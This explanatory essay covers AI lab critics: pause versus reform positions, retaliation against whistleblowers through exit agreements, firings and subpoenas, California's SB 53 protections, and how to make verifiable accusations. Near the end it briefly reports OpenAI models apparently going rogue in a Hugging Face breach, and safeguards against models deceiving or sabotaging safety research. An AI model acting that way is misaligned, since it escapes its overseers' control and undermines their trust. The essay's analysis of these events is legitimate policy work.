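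| Dario Amodei | Audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit and power to block risky training | Yes, but more slowly |
| Ban RSI | No use of AI for AI research | Yes, if people do the research |
| PauseAI US | A halt to frontier AI development | No |
| MIRI | Every lab stops | No |

METR is near the reformist end partly because its job is to evaluate AI models. An evaluator that demanded a stop regardless of its test results would struggle to convince anyone that its next test was fair. METR can still report findings that give others a reason to demand a stop.

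The groups at opposite ends of the table need some of the same tools. An international halt would fail if countries could not check that others were complying, so abolitionists also have a use for the tools that the July letter requests. MIRI has worked on this problem, and Mowshowitz mentions its finding that a model's internal activations can be reproduced exactly if the developer reports enough information. This might help an inspector check what a company had been running.

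### Wanting a halt while asking for improvements

Many critics demand both a stop and safer development. Protesters outside OpenAI in October wanted a freeze on rapid AI development and better regulation from Congress, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). Karnofsky wanted the world to pause and spent months promoting scaling policies. The two demands are consistent if safer development is a fallback. For example, a critic can tell a lab to stop and add that, while it continues, it should at least protect its models from theft.

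One test of what a critic wants is whether they would drop the demand for a stop if the lab met every other request. Mowshowitz probably would in most cases. Before the Hugging Face breach, he took a reformist position with strict conditions, opposing forced slowdowns for their own sake but wanting any lab that failed safety requirements to pause until it could pass them. Soares probably would not, since he doubts that security measures or oversight could contain AI that was rapidly improving itself. Critics contradict themselves if they tell the public that no safeguard can be enough and then tell a lab that ten changes would make its next model acceptable.

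Hubinger thought the two positions could merge, because a full stop is just a scaling policy whose conditions are nearly impossible to meet. A commenter who defended the Future of Life Institute's letter gave a good answer, arguing that a company that pauses until it believes its work is safe faces the same competitive pressure to resume as it did to continue. The commenter wanted the company to prove safety to an outside body before resuming, and to accept that this might never be possible. Anthropic later rewrote its own conditions, as one would expect from this argument. So a critic who asks for a conditional pause should say who decides when it ends.

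Even a consistent pair of demands can work badly in practice if the smaller one reduces support for the larger one. Suppose the risk of disaster is 20% if development continues and 2% if it halts, and the chance of a halt is 10%. The overall risk is:

(0.1 × 2%) + (0.9 × 20%) = 18.2%

Now suppose that a reform cuts the risk of continued development to 15% but reassures the public so much that a halt becomes impossible. The overall risk is then 15%, so the reform was worth it. If the reform had cut the risk only to 19%, the critic would have done better not to ask for it. On these invented numbers, someone who wants a halt can safely ask for large improvements, but should be wary of small ones that a company can advertise.

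Nobody has measured whether reforms reduce support for a halt. They didn't seem to for the state lawmakers, who passed laws based partly on the labs' own frameworks and then called for a coordinated slowdown. Christiano had predicted that scaling policies would make stronger regulation easier, and their case supports his prediction more than it supports the fear that policymakers would be satisfied.

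Critics can also lower the risk by how they word a request. Campos proposed renaming the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and opening each one with a statement that its authors could not show it was sufficient to manage catastrophic risks. An abolitionist asking a lab for better security could similarly state in the request that better security would not make training the next model acceptable.

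## What public criticism costs an individual, and what protects them

There are good records of AI lab critics risking their shares, losing jobs, needing lawyers and facing harassment. The evidence that critics also lose friends and future jobs consists mainly of reported fears. These fears may still be reasonable, because employers rarely admit to rejecting an applicant for being outspoken, and friends usually drift apart without saying why.

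Corporate fraud offers a larger sample. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied frauds at large American companies from 1996 to 2004. Of the employees who had exposed a fraud under their own names, 82% said that their employer had fired them, pushed them into quitting or significantly changed their duties. But executives who may go to prison for fraud have a stronger motive to retaliate than lab executives whose safety report a researcher has called weak.

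### How OpenAI tied shares to silence

Technology companies often pay staff partly in equity, which vests (becomes the employee's own) after a set period of work. Someone who resigns normally keeps the vested part and loses the rest. OpenAI's contracts put the vested part at risk too, in four steps:

1. An employee who left had to sign a release, giving up legal claims against OpenAI, within 60 days in order to keep vested equity. Hasnain quotes a separation letter that set out this condition in plain language.
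2. The release did much more than settle claims. In a passage that Willison (2024) reproduced, the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper reported that it banned former employees from criticizing OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and from acknowledging that the agreement existed.
3. OpenAI often gave people only a week to sign. In messages that Vox published, it discouraged one person from taking time to consult a lawyer, although it extended the deadline for those who pushed back.
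4. OpenAI also controlled the occasions on which employees could sell their shares. When some of them objected to losing their equity, it warned that they might be unable to take part in future sales. Shares in a private company are of little use to someone who can't sell them.

The secrecy clause protected the other terms because people who had signed could not warn those about to leave, and outsiders could not tell whether a former employee's silence meant approval.

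Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left. He later wrote in a public comment that the equity he expected to lose by refusing made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. The New York Times put its value at about $1.7 million. He wanted to stay free to criticize OpenAI, but he did not yet know what he would say and wasn't sure the sacrifice was worth it. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

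Piper reported on the contracts on 17 May 2024. The next day, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. According to *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he admitted that the provision should never have existed and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

Four days later Vox published documents that made this harder to believe. Business Insider reported that Altman had signed incorporation papers in April 2023 that related to canceling equity, and Gizmodo reported that other senior executives had signed similar documents. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it only about a month earlier. But Kwon had signed the separation letter himself. The papers don't prove what Altman knew, because an executive can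 sign a long legal document without reading it all. Kwon is harder to excuse because his letter was short and stated the condition directly.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not canceled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (Bloomberg, 2024) reports that the company also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it, except those whose agreements were mutual. Senior people are the most likely to have negotiated mutual agreements, so the exception may still silence some of those who know the most. In June, after further complaints, OpenAI said that former employees could sell shares on the same terms as current ones.

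Kokotajlo therefore seems to have kept his equity. When he refused to sign, he risked most of his family's wealth with no reason to expect its return, and his refusal helped free hundreds of others from the same terms.

Some members of the AI safety community wanted funders to compensate him, to encourage more people to refuse such agreements. Others thought the money would be better spent on a lawsuit, because a court ruling against the threat would help every departing employee, including those who never heard of the compensation. But a lawsuit could take years and might fail, while a fund can pay one person quickly.

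In June 2024, a group of current and former lab employees published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes their complaint that OpenAI had used "hardball tactics" to keep workers quiet. Seven of the 13 signed by name, but all four who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous.

The following April, 12 former employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reports that one of them, Todor Markov, said in a court declaration that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew about the exit agreements. By then Markov worked for Anthropic, a competitor, but a false statement in a court declaration can have legal consequences.

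### Anthropic's severance agreements

Anthropic was also using non-disparagement agreements when OpenAI's contracts became public. Few outsiders knew this until July 2024, when Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure wrote that Anthropic had asked departing employees to sign agreements they could not mention.

Anthropic's co-founder McCandlish replied for the company in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*. He said Anthropic had never tied such terms to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. It had been removing them since 1 June because they conflicted with its mission. Anyone who had signed was free to say so, and Anthropic would not enforce the agreements against people who raised safety concerns. He said the company regretted that some agreements had been "unclear on this point".

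Habryka called the last statement a "straightforward lie". He said the agreements he had seen unambiguously forbade people to reveal that they existed. Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic employee who had moved to Google DeepMind, confirmed that his own agreement was explicit about this. He also asked whether Anthropic still meant to enforce the agreements on matters other than safety. Anthropic then released him from his agreement completely, though he noted that its position on other people remained unclear.

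McCandlish later clarified that Anthropic was not denying that it had offered confidential non-disparagement agreements, and that everyone who had signed one could now say so. Anthropic would continue to honor its own obligations, for example under mutual agreements. This corrected the misleading impression, but McCandlish did not explain why the first statement had called explicit terms unclear. Nanda's agreement was explicit, though some agreements that nobody has published could have been unclear.

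Anthropic's terms were less coercive than OpenAI's. Someone who refused to sign at Anthropic would lose a severance payment, while at OpenAI they risked losing pay they had already earned. But a person who has just lost a job may badly need the severance, and Anthropic's secrecy clause hid the practice just as well. Lawyers often include non-disparagement and secrecy clauses in standard severance letters, so Anthropic may have adopted them without much thought. It had less excuse for staying silent after the outcry over OpenAI in May 2024, but it didn't disclose its own practice until Habryka wrote about it.

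### Leopold Aschenbrenner, Timnit Gebru and Jacob Coxon

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the team studying how to control superhuman AI, in April 2024. Press reports said the company had accused him of leaking information. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. He said that he shared the memo with some board members after a serious security incident, and that the personnel department then gave him a formal warning.

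He said the alleged leak was a document about preparing for advanced AI that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing what he considered sensitive. OpenAI objected to a line about when the company expected such AI. He said the company told him that the memo was a major reason it had fired him rather than giving him another warning. He also said he had refused to sign the exit agreement, although equity worth nearly $1 million depended on it.

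OpenAI told The New York Times that his security concerns did not lead to his dismissal and that it disagreed with many of his claims about its work. It said it had told the board about the incident before he joined.

Both accounts could be partly true. Aschenbrenner may have broken the rules by sending an internal document to outsiders, and the memo may have made his managers less willing to forgive him. The Times confirmed that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, so he had grounds for concern, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI fired him. Determining the reason would require his personnel file and a comparison with how the company treated other employees who shared documents.

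Timnit Gebru's dispute with Google began with a research paper she wrote with several colleagues while co-leading its Ethical AI team. The paper discussed the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they learn. (She has since become a prominent critic of the AI safety community, which she thinks neglects present harms.) In late 2020 Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. She asked who had reviewed it and how, and said that if Google would not meet her conditions, she would arrange a date to leave.

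Google replied that it accepted Gebru's resignation with immediate effect. It cited an email in which she had urged colleagues to stop working on its diversity programs, arguing that they achieved nothing. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said the paper had ignored relevant work and that her team had submitted it for review only a day before its deadline. Gebru says Google fired her. She had raised the possibility of leaving, but Google chose the day and did not give her the discussion she had asked for, so "fired" seems more accurate than "resigned".

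Thousands of people, including many Google employees, signed a letter protesting Timnit Gebru's departure from Google. Google's chief executive apologized for the doubts her departure had caused, and the company later changed how it handles sensitive exits. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" appeared in March 2021 with her name on it. The Verge documented months of online harassment against her, some of it from fake accounts.

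Jacob Coxon left Anthropic by choice in September 2026. Mills reported that he had been there for four months and that his first shares would have vested two months later. He therefore gave up unvested equity, which any employee loses by resigning early. He still had a financial tie to the industry through his shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. But he criticized OpenAI as well, and harsher regulation of both companies would probably reduce the value of those shares.

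According to paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, Coxon's seven posts had 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as the 2024 resignation of Jan Leike, who had co-led Aschenbrenner's team at OpenAI. Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reported that Senator Bernie Sanders supported Coxon and planned a bill to pause AI development. A week after resigning, Coxon was due to appear at an event with Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

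The attacks began at about the same time. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) accepted that Coxon's fears seemed sincere but argued that he had held them before joining either lab, and that an organized network had helped him plan his exit for the greatest effect. Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (2026) cited unnamed sources who claimed that a public relations firm with AI safety clients had booked his interviews, although he had said he was not working with any third party.

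If the second claim is true, Coxon misled people about his independence, which is a fair criticism. Neither claim is very relevant to his warning, part of which current Anthropic employees had already confirmed. Nolan (2026), *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes Samuel Marks as writing that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

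Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, described a wave of accounts on X that attacked former employees and organizations that warn about AI, accusing them of running a paid influence campaign. Johnston argued that industry insiders and political groups were promoting much of this to keep AI unregulated. He runs a watchdog group that has been in a legal dispute with OpenAI, so he is not a neutral observer. He conceded that well-funded groups are trying to spread warnings about AI, and that people should be skeptical of any powerful interest group.

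Aschenbrenner and Gebru both raised their concerns inside their companies first, but this did not protect them. Both lost their jobs before they had made their main criticisms in public. Coxon told the public and his company at almost the same time, so he could choose when to speak out. He was not dismissed, but he drew far more personal attention than most people would be comfortable with.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

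Critics who have never worked for a lab may still need a lawyer. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed documents from at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, including Encode, the Future of Life Institute and Johnston's group, the Midas Project. OpenAI issued the subpoenas as part of Musk's lawsuit, though none of the seven was a party to it.

A sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to Nathan Calvin of Encode at his home while he was having dinner with his wife. It asked for, among other things, his private messages about SB 53, a bill Encode was supporting at the time. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said OpenAI wanted a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and partner organization his group had spoken to about the company's restructuring.

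Kwon explained that Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case and that other groups had campaigned against the restructuring around the same time. OpenAI wanted to know who was funding them and whether they were coordinating with Musk, who owned a competitor. Encode and the Midas Project both denied that Musk funded them.

It was reasonable for OpenAI to ask about Musk's money, since he had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. But OpenAI did not need a list of journalists or messages about a state bill to learn about funding. The breadth of the requests gives critics some reason to suspect intimidation, although lawyers in large cases routinely ask for more than they expect to get.

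The subpoenas also had effects regardless of OpenAI's motive. A small group has to pay a lawyer to answer or contest a subpoena, and its staff lose working time. Johnston told NBC News that insurers refused to cover the Midas Project against lawsuits after it received the subpoena. An organization without that cover may decide not to publish a criticism it believes, because losing a single lawsuit could force it to close.

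Joshua Achiam, the OpenAI employee who feared for his career when he criticized the subpoenas, still worked there nine months later, when he signed "Pacing the Frontier" under his own name. He was fairly senior and well known, so a junior colleague could not safely assume the same treatment.

### Future jobs, friendships and anonymous signatures

Critics who became famous have mostly found work. Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, Gebru founded a research institute, and Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that soon managed more than a billion dollars. But all three created their own organizations, so their success is weak evidence that another lab would have hired them. Markov's case is better evidence, since he was still working at Anthropic more than a year after he accused Altman of lying. Labs compete hard for good researchers and may not mind hiring someone who criticized a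 rival. The risk is greater for a policy specialist whose only likely employers are three labs and a few nonprofits.

There is even less evidence about friendships, and it rests largely on Dan Hendrycks's unconfirmed claim about the groups that would not sign the statement against Anthropic. Friends can also add pressure in the other direction. Some lab employees face constant criticism from friends who think they should resign.

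The signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" offer one rough measure of caution. The list that akrolsmir saved on 28 July 2026 has 1,134 entries, of which 267 are anonymous:

267 ÷ 1,134 = 23.5%, or about 24%

This percentage does not measure fear of employers alone. The letter did not accuse any company, and Amodei and several chief scientists signed it by name. An employee of Anthropic or OpenAI therefore had little reason to expect punishment for signing. The anonymous signers who left comments did not say why they hid their names. Some may have wanted to avoid journalists, online abuse or questions from relatives, and others may prefer not to put their names on petitions.

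The figure could also understate the fear, because the most frightened employees may not have signed. Yet some people who gave their names were blunt. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his company was contributing to a race that makes catastrophe more likely, and Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called the industry's course "insane and suicidal". A better test would be to ask anonymous signers in confidence what they were afraid of, then compare companies that had endorsed the letter with those that had not.

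### What the law protects

SB 53, which took effect in California in January 2026, was the first American state law with whistleblower protections written for frontier AI. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's transparency rules. They are protected even if they turn out to be wrong, as long as they had reasonable cause to believe what they reported.

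Like Anthropic's draft bill, the law sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers may not punish an employee for a protected report or use a contract to prevent one. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway. A court can order the company to pay the legal fees of an employee who wins. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

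The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect more people and more kinds of reports.

| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and contractors generally |
| What they can report | Catastrophic dangers and violations of SB 53 | Violations of federal law, serious dangers to public safety, health or national security, and security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology |
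| To whom | California's attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and certain colleagues who can investigate or correct the problem | Federal regulators and law enforcement, Congress, and managers |
| Statements to the press or public | No protection | No protection |

Applying SB 53 to the earlier cases as if they had happened in 2026 shows its gaps. Gebru's paper was mostly about harms far below the law's threshold. Aschenbrenner's memo to the board might have been protected if managing catastrophic risks was part of his job, but sending a document to outside researchers would not have been. Coxon trained models, so he might not have been a protected employee, and the law does not cover posts on X. It also does not protect outside critics such as Calvin from subpoenas.

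Some older laws fill part of the gap. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the government or to a manager. A federal rule forbids companies to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and in July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the commission that OpenAI's agreements had violated that rule. Since Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has also protected its employees. The act bars public companies from retaliating against people who report suspected shareholder fraud to a manager, a federal agency or Congress. It would probably cover an employee who reported a reasonable belief that Anthropic had misled investors about its safeguards.

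All these laws favor reports to officials over statements to the public. This makes sense for confidential details that could help an attacker, but it gives little help to an employee who thinks the lab is acting recklessly within the law. An official may have no power to act on the employee's report, and the law does not protect an employee who then speaks publicly.

### Steps to take before speaking

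1. Get advice from a lawyer who doesn't work for the company, before signing, copying or publishing anything. Federal law lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime or other violation. Nonprofits such as Whistleblower Aid and The Signals Network can help people who cannot afford a lawyer.
2. Collect every agreement with the company, including the offer letter, equity plan and confidentiality terms. Work out which shares have vested, who can stop a sale, and what an exit agreement would add. Ask for any short deadline to be extended, in writing.
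3. Choose the audience with the law in mind. A report to a regulator may have protection that the same words in a newspaper would lack. Someone planning to do both should ask the lawyer which should come first.
4. Keep a dated private record of events and conversations, and leave the company's documents where they are unless the lawyer advises otherwise. Taking files can give an employer a separate and legitimate reason for dismissal.
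5. Add up the possible losses. Someone with $40,000 in savings and expenses of $5,000 a month can manage for eight months without pay, before any legal bills. A researcher on an H-1B visa generally has no more than 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the United States.
6. Prepare for publicity by securing personal accounts, removing home addresses from public websites where possible, and warning family and close friends. It's kinder for a friend at the lab to hear about the criticism from the critic than from a reporter.
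7. Disclose any remaining shares, paid work for a competitor, and help from advocates or a public relations firm. Former employees can also publish a dated list of the agreements that limit what they say, so that readers know how to interpret their silence on other subjects.

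## Writing a criticism that others can check

On 29 August 2025, the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking a promise about AI safety. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without a model card, its usual report on safety tests. The parliamentarians called this "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

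"Google broke its promise" is hard to check because it leaves out which promise Google made and how Google broke it. A critic can fix this by splitting the accusation into smaller claims, each with its own evidence.

### Eight steps, applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro

A criticism is easier to check if it starts by quoting the commitment exactly. Google was one of 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The full text is in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it, to report its capabilities and limitations publicly, and to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders help assess the risks. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a background paper for the letter, shortened one passage,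 so companies seemed to have promised to consider "external evaluations". The original wording is "internal and external evaluations as appropriate", which makes outside testing sound less like a requirement.

A critic also needs to give the commitment's date. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) appeared on 21 May 2024, but both Nolan and TIME put the summit in February. The mistake does no harm here, but a wrong date would matter if a company had revised its policy several times, because the critic would have to show which version applied on the day in question.

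The next step is to show what the company did, with a date for each event.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases the model as "experimental", with no safety report |
| 3 April | A Google product head says the experimental label explains the missing report and that Google has already run safety tests |
| 9 April | Fortune reports that Google did not answer direct questions about government testing |
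| 16 April | Google publishes a short model card, 22 days after the release |
| 28 April | Google adds a 17-page document that mentions outside testers but does not name them |
| 29 August | TIME reports Google's statement that the UK AI Security Institute received the model only after its release |

PauseAI linked to archived copies of the model card from before and after the 28 April update, so readers could check what Google had added.

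The critic then has to separate facts from inferences. "Google broke its promise", for example, contains at least six claims, and the evidence supports only some of them.

| Claim | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Google released the model before publishing a safety report | True |
| Google had promised to publish the report by the release date | False for the Seoul commitments, which set no deadline for such reports |
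| Google did not test the model before releasing it | Unsupported: Google says it did, and outsiders cannot check |
| The UK AI Security Institute had no access before the release | True, by Google's own account |
| Google had promised the institute early access | False: companies agreed only to consider outside results "as appropriate" |
| Google did not explain how governments were involved | True for five months; whether this broke the promise depends on how long a company may take |

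PauseAI concluded that Google had violated the "spirit" of the commitment on risk assessment and had "explicitly" violated the one on explaining what role outsiders play. PauseAI was right to treat the two differently, but "explicitly" is too strong for a promise without a deadline. One defender of Google pointed out that the promise to report capabilities had no deadline either. Someone replied that people naturally understand such a promise to mean that the report will come in time to be useful. That reading is fair, but it is an inference, and the critic should label it as one.

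Google's excuse that the release was experimental is weak, because Google had described experimental releases as limited, yet opened this one to all its free users within days.

The next step is to disclose any ties that could affect the criticism. PauseAI wants a halt to frontier AI development, so its case becomes stronger when voluntary promises fail. Its UK director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that pledges should give way to "real regulation" and that the group had focused on Google because DeepMind is based in London. A critic from Apollo Research would have had a different tie to disclose, since Google named Apollo as one of the model's outside testers.

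The critic should then seek a reply, preferably by asking a separate question about each claim. The Brennan Center for Justice (2025), a policy institute, asked technology companies that had signed voluntary agreements to address each numbered commitment by a deadline, and later published the correspondence. In the Google case, the most damaging fact came from the company's answer to TIME, which confirmed that the UK institute had received the model late. PauseAI could not have established this from public documents.

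The criticism also has to name a remedy. The letter asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, publish safety reports on a set timetable, and name the outside testers and give the dates of their tests. One AI safety researcher would have preferred to give companies a month after release, because a same-day deadline might make them rush their tests. He also thought public release was the wrong moment to focus on, since most of the risk comes from models that companies use internally, so critics who agree with him should ask for a different remedy.

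The last step is to publish corrections. PauseAI wrote that the first safety report came "almost a month" after the release, but the gap was 22 days, which is closer to three weeks. Google's August statement also made part of the complaint outdated. A useful correction includes its date, what was wrong, and whether the conclusion has changed.

After these steps, the criticism might read as follows:

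> Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published its first safety report 22 days later. In May 2024 it had promised to explain whether and how governments help assess its models' risks. In April it did not answer reporters who asked whether governments had tested this model. In August it said the UK AI Security Institute had received the model only after release. The promise had no deadline, but we think five months was too long. Google says it is fulfilling its commitments. We ask it to name its outside testers, with dates, in every future model card. We campaign for a halt to frontier AI development.

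This is milder than the letter but harder for Google to dismiss. A reader can accept every fact in it and still disagree about the five months.

### AI Lab Watch's scorecard

Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch in 2024, working alone and without funding. He listed actions he thought labs should take, then scored each lab on whether it had taken them. A scorecard like this, or like the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, puts scattered facts in one place and shows which companies have published nothing on a subject. The total score is harder to justify because it depends on how much weight the author gives each item. If a lab scores 80% on security and 20% on governance, its total is 50% with equal weights but 65% if security counts three times as much.

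Readers found problems within days. A commenter from the Center for AI Safety objected that Microsoft had received 1% for risk assessment although it had promised to check for the relevant hazards. The commenter also thought the scorecard focused too much on rogue AI. Another reader noticed that labs could lose points for lacking safeguards that their current models did not yet need, and Stein-Perlman agreed that this part was flawed. When someone asked for a way to try different weights, he published the scores as a spreadsheet. He noted that some totals were a point higher there, probably because the website rounded down.

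Stein-Perlman later rebuilt the scorecard from scratch. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. One reader asked what a score of 50% meant. Stein-Perlman still thought the numbers were much better than nothing, and someone who had worked on the site's design said the numbers helped readers find the interesting parts.

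Stein-Perlman's criticism of individual documents is easier to check. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* compares what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic concluded about their models' dangerous capabilities with the test results they published. He argued that the results often looked strong and that the companies usually did not explain why those results indicated safety. Readers can check the same reports for the missing explanation. A company can also respond to this criticism by adding the explanation, while a company that objects to its score can only dispute the weights.

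### The Midas Project's investigations

In June 2025 the Midas Project, Tyler Johnston's watchdog group, published *The OpenAI Files* with another nonprofit, the Tech Oversight Project. The report runs to more than 50 pages and covers OpenAI's restructuring, safety and transparency, conflicts of interest, and Sam Altman's integrity. It draws on more than 200 sources, including testimony from dozens of former employees, according to the Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025).

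An archive like *The OpenAI Files* (2025) is strongest where OpenAI's own documents settle the matter. For example, it records that OpenAI once capped investors' profits at 100 times their investment and then announced that it would remove the cap. Claims about character are harder to document. In the press release, the Tech Oversight Project's director stated as a finding that Altman had "repeatedly lied to board members". Former OpenAI board members have accused him of this, but a careful critic would name the accuser, describe the statement alleged to be a lie and give Altman's answer.

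Johnston had been collecting public information about OpenAI for about a year, according to *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works*. Such a collection can go out of date, so it helps that the site shows when it was last updated, but readers also need to know what changed.

The Midas Project made a much narrower accusation in February 2026. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework required protections against such a model behaving deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI appeared to have released GPT-5.3-Codex without them.

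*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the protections were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It believed this model could not, but admitted it had no definitive way to measure that. Nathan Calvin of Encode read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before the release.

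Both sides agreed on the model's risk category, and OpenAI defended the release by saying that the protections weren't required, rather than that it had used them. The dispute was therefore mostly about what one passage in a public document meant. This makes the allegation easier to judge than most of those in *The OpenAI Files*, even though an accusation of breaking the law is more serious. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no enforcement action appears to have become public.

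Fortune updated its story the same day. It moved OpenAI's denial higher, changed the headline to make clear that OpenAI disputed the claim, and explained both changes in a note at the end.

After the Hugging Face breach in July, Johnston said the models involved could clearly work independently for long periods. But those were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, so the breach isn't evidence of what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February. Johnston also thought the newer models had probably reached "Critical", the framework's highest risk level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. He made this argument more credible by conceding that the wording left room for doubt, because the threshold mentions flaws "of all severity levels" and the breach may not have involved the most severe kind (Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*).

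The Midas Project has also checked a promise that did have a deadline. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next AI summit, held in France in February 2025. When the summit arrived, The Midas Project (2025) reported that most of the 16 original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. A reader could check much of this by looking for each company's framework.

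### Common failures

Some criticism depends on insiders whom nobody else can question. A reader can't check a claim like "People at the lab say the tests were rushed." A critic would help readers by saying how many people said so, whether they worked on the tests themselves, and which record would prove them wrong. Documents are better still. OpenAI's exit contracts became a scandal partly because Vox published the documents, so readers did not have to trust unnamed former employees.

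Critics also sometimes treat a changed policy as a broken promise. Suppose a lab promises to publish safety reports within 30 days of a release, then changes the limit to 60 days on 1 March. A report that takes 45 days breaks the promise if the model was released on 10 January, but meets the new limit if the model was released on 10 March. The critic can still object that the new rule is worse. The Seoul commitments let companies change their approach if they publish their reasons, so a critic should check whether a company has published them before accusing it of a breach.

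Hidden funding can distract readers from a sound argument. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* reported on fellowships from the Tarbell Center that placed young journalists at outlets such as Bloomberg and NBC News. The fellows had complete editorial independence, but supporters of faster AI development still accused the newsrooms of favoring an ideology. A critic with similar funding ties should disclose them in the criticism itself, because readers who learn about them from an opponent will wonder what else the critic left out.

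A critic who is afraid of making a mistake may hedge so much that no allegation is left. "Google published no safety report for 22 days" is more useful than "Some observers might feel that certain labs could do more to be transparent" because it is easier to prove wrong. Critics should express doubt only about the claims that are uncertain and state the rest plainly.

### Deciding in advance what counts as success

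As TIME and Nolan report them, the letter's three requests to Google had no deadline. Without one, PauseAI could call almost any later improvement a victory, and Google could say it was still working on the requests.

In a firmer version, PauseAI might have asked Google to publish a rule by 31 December 2025 promising a safety report within 30 days of each major release, with the names of all outside testers. PauseAI could have announced beforehand that it would count publishing the rule and following it for the next major model as success, publishing it without following it as partial success, and a general assurance that Google takes safety seriously as failure. Someone outside PauseAI should score the result.

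Google met part of one request almost immediately by giving TIME the names of three outside testers. It was answering questions about the letter, so the letter probably prompted the disclosure.

Later changes are harder to attribute. European rules that took effect in August 2025 require frontier developers to have safety frameworks, and California's SB 53 added its own requirements the following January. If Google published its reports faster in 2026, it might have been responding to either law.

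Comparing Google with labs that the letter did not mention would help estimate the letter's effect. Suppose Google's average delay fell from 22 days to 5, while the average at three other labs fell from 20 days to 8. Google improved by 17 days and the others by 12, so the letter might explain about 5 of Google's 17 days. Labs release few major models a year, so even those 5 days could be due to chance. The letter might also have led the other labs to shorten their delays, in which case the comparison would understate its effect.
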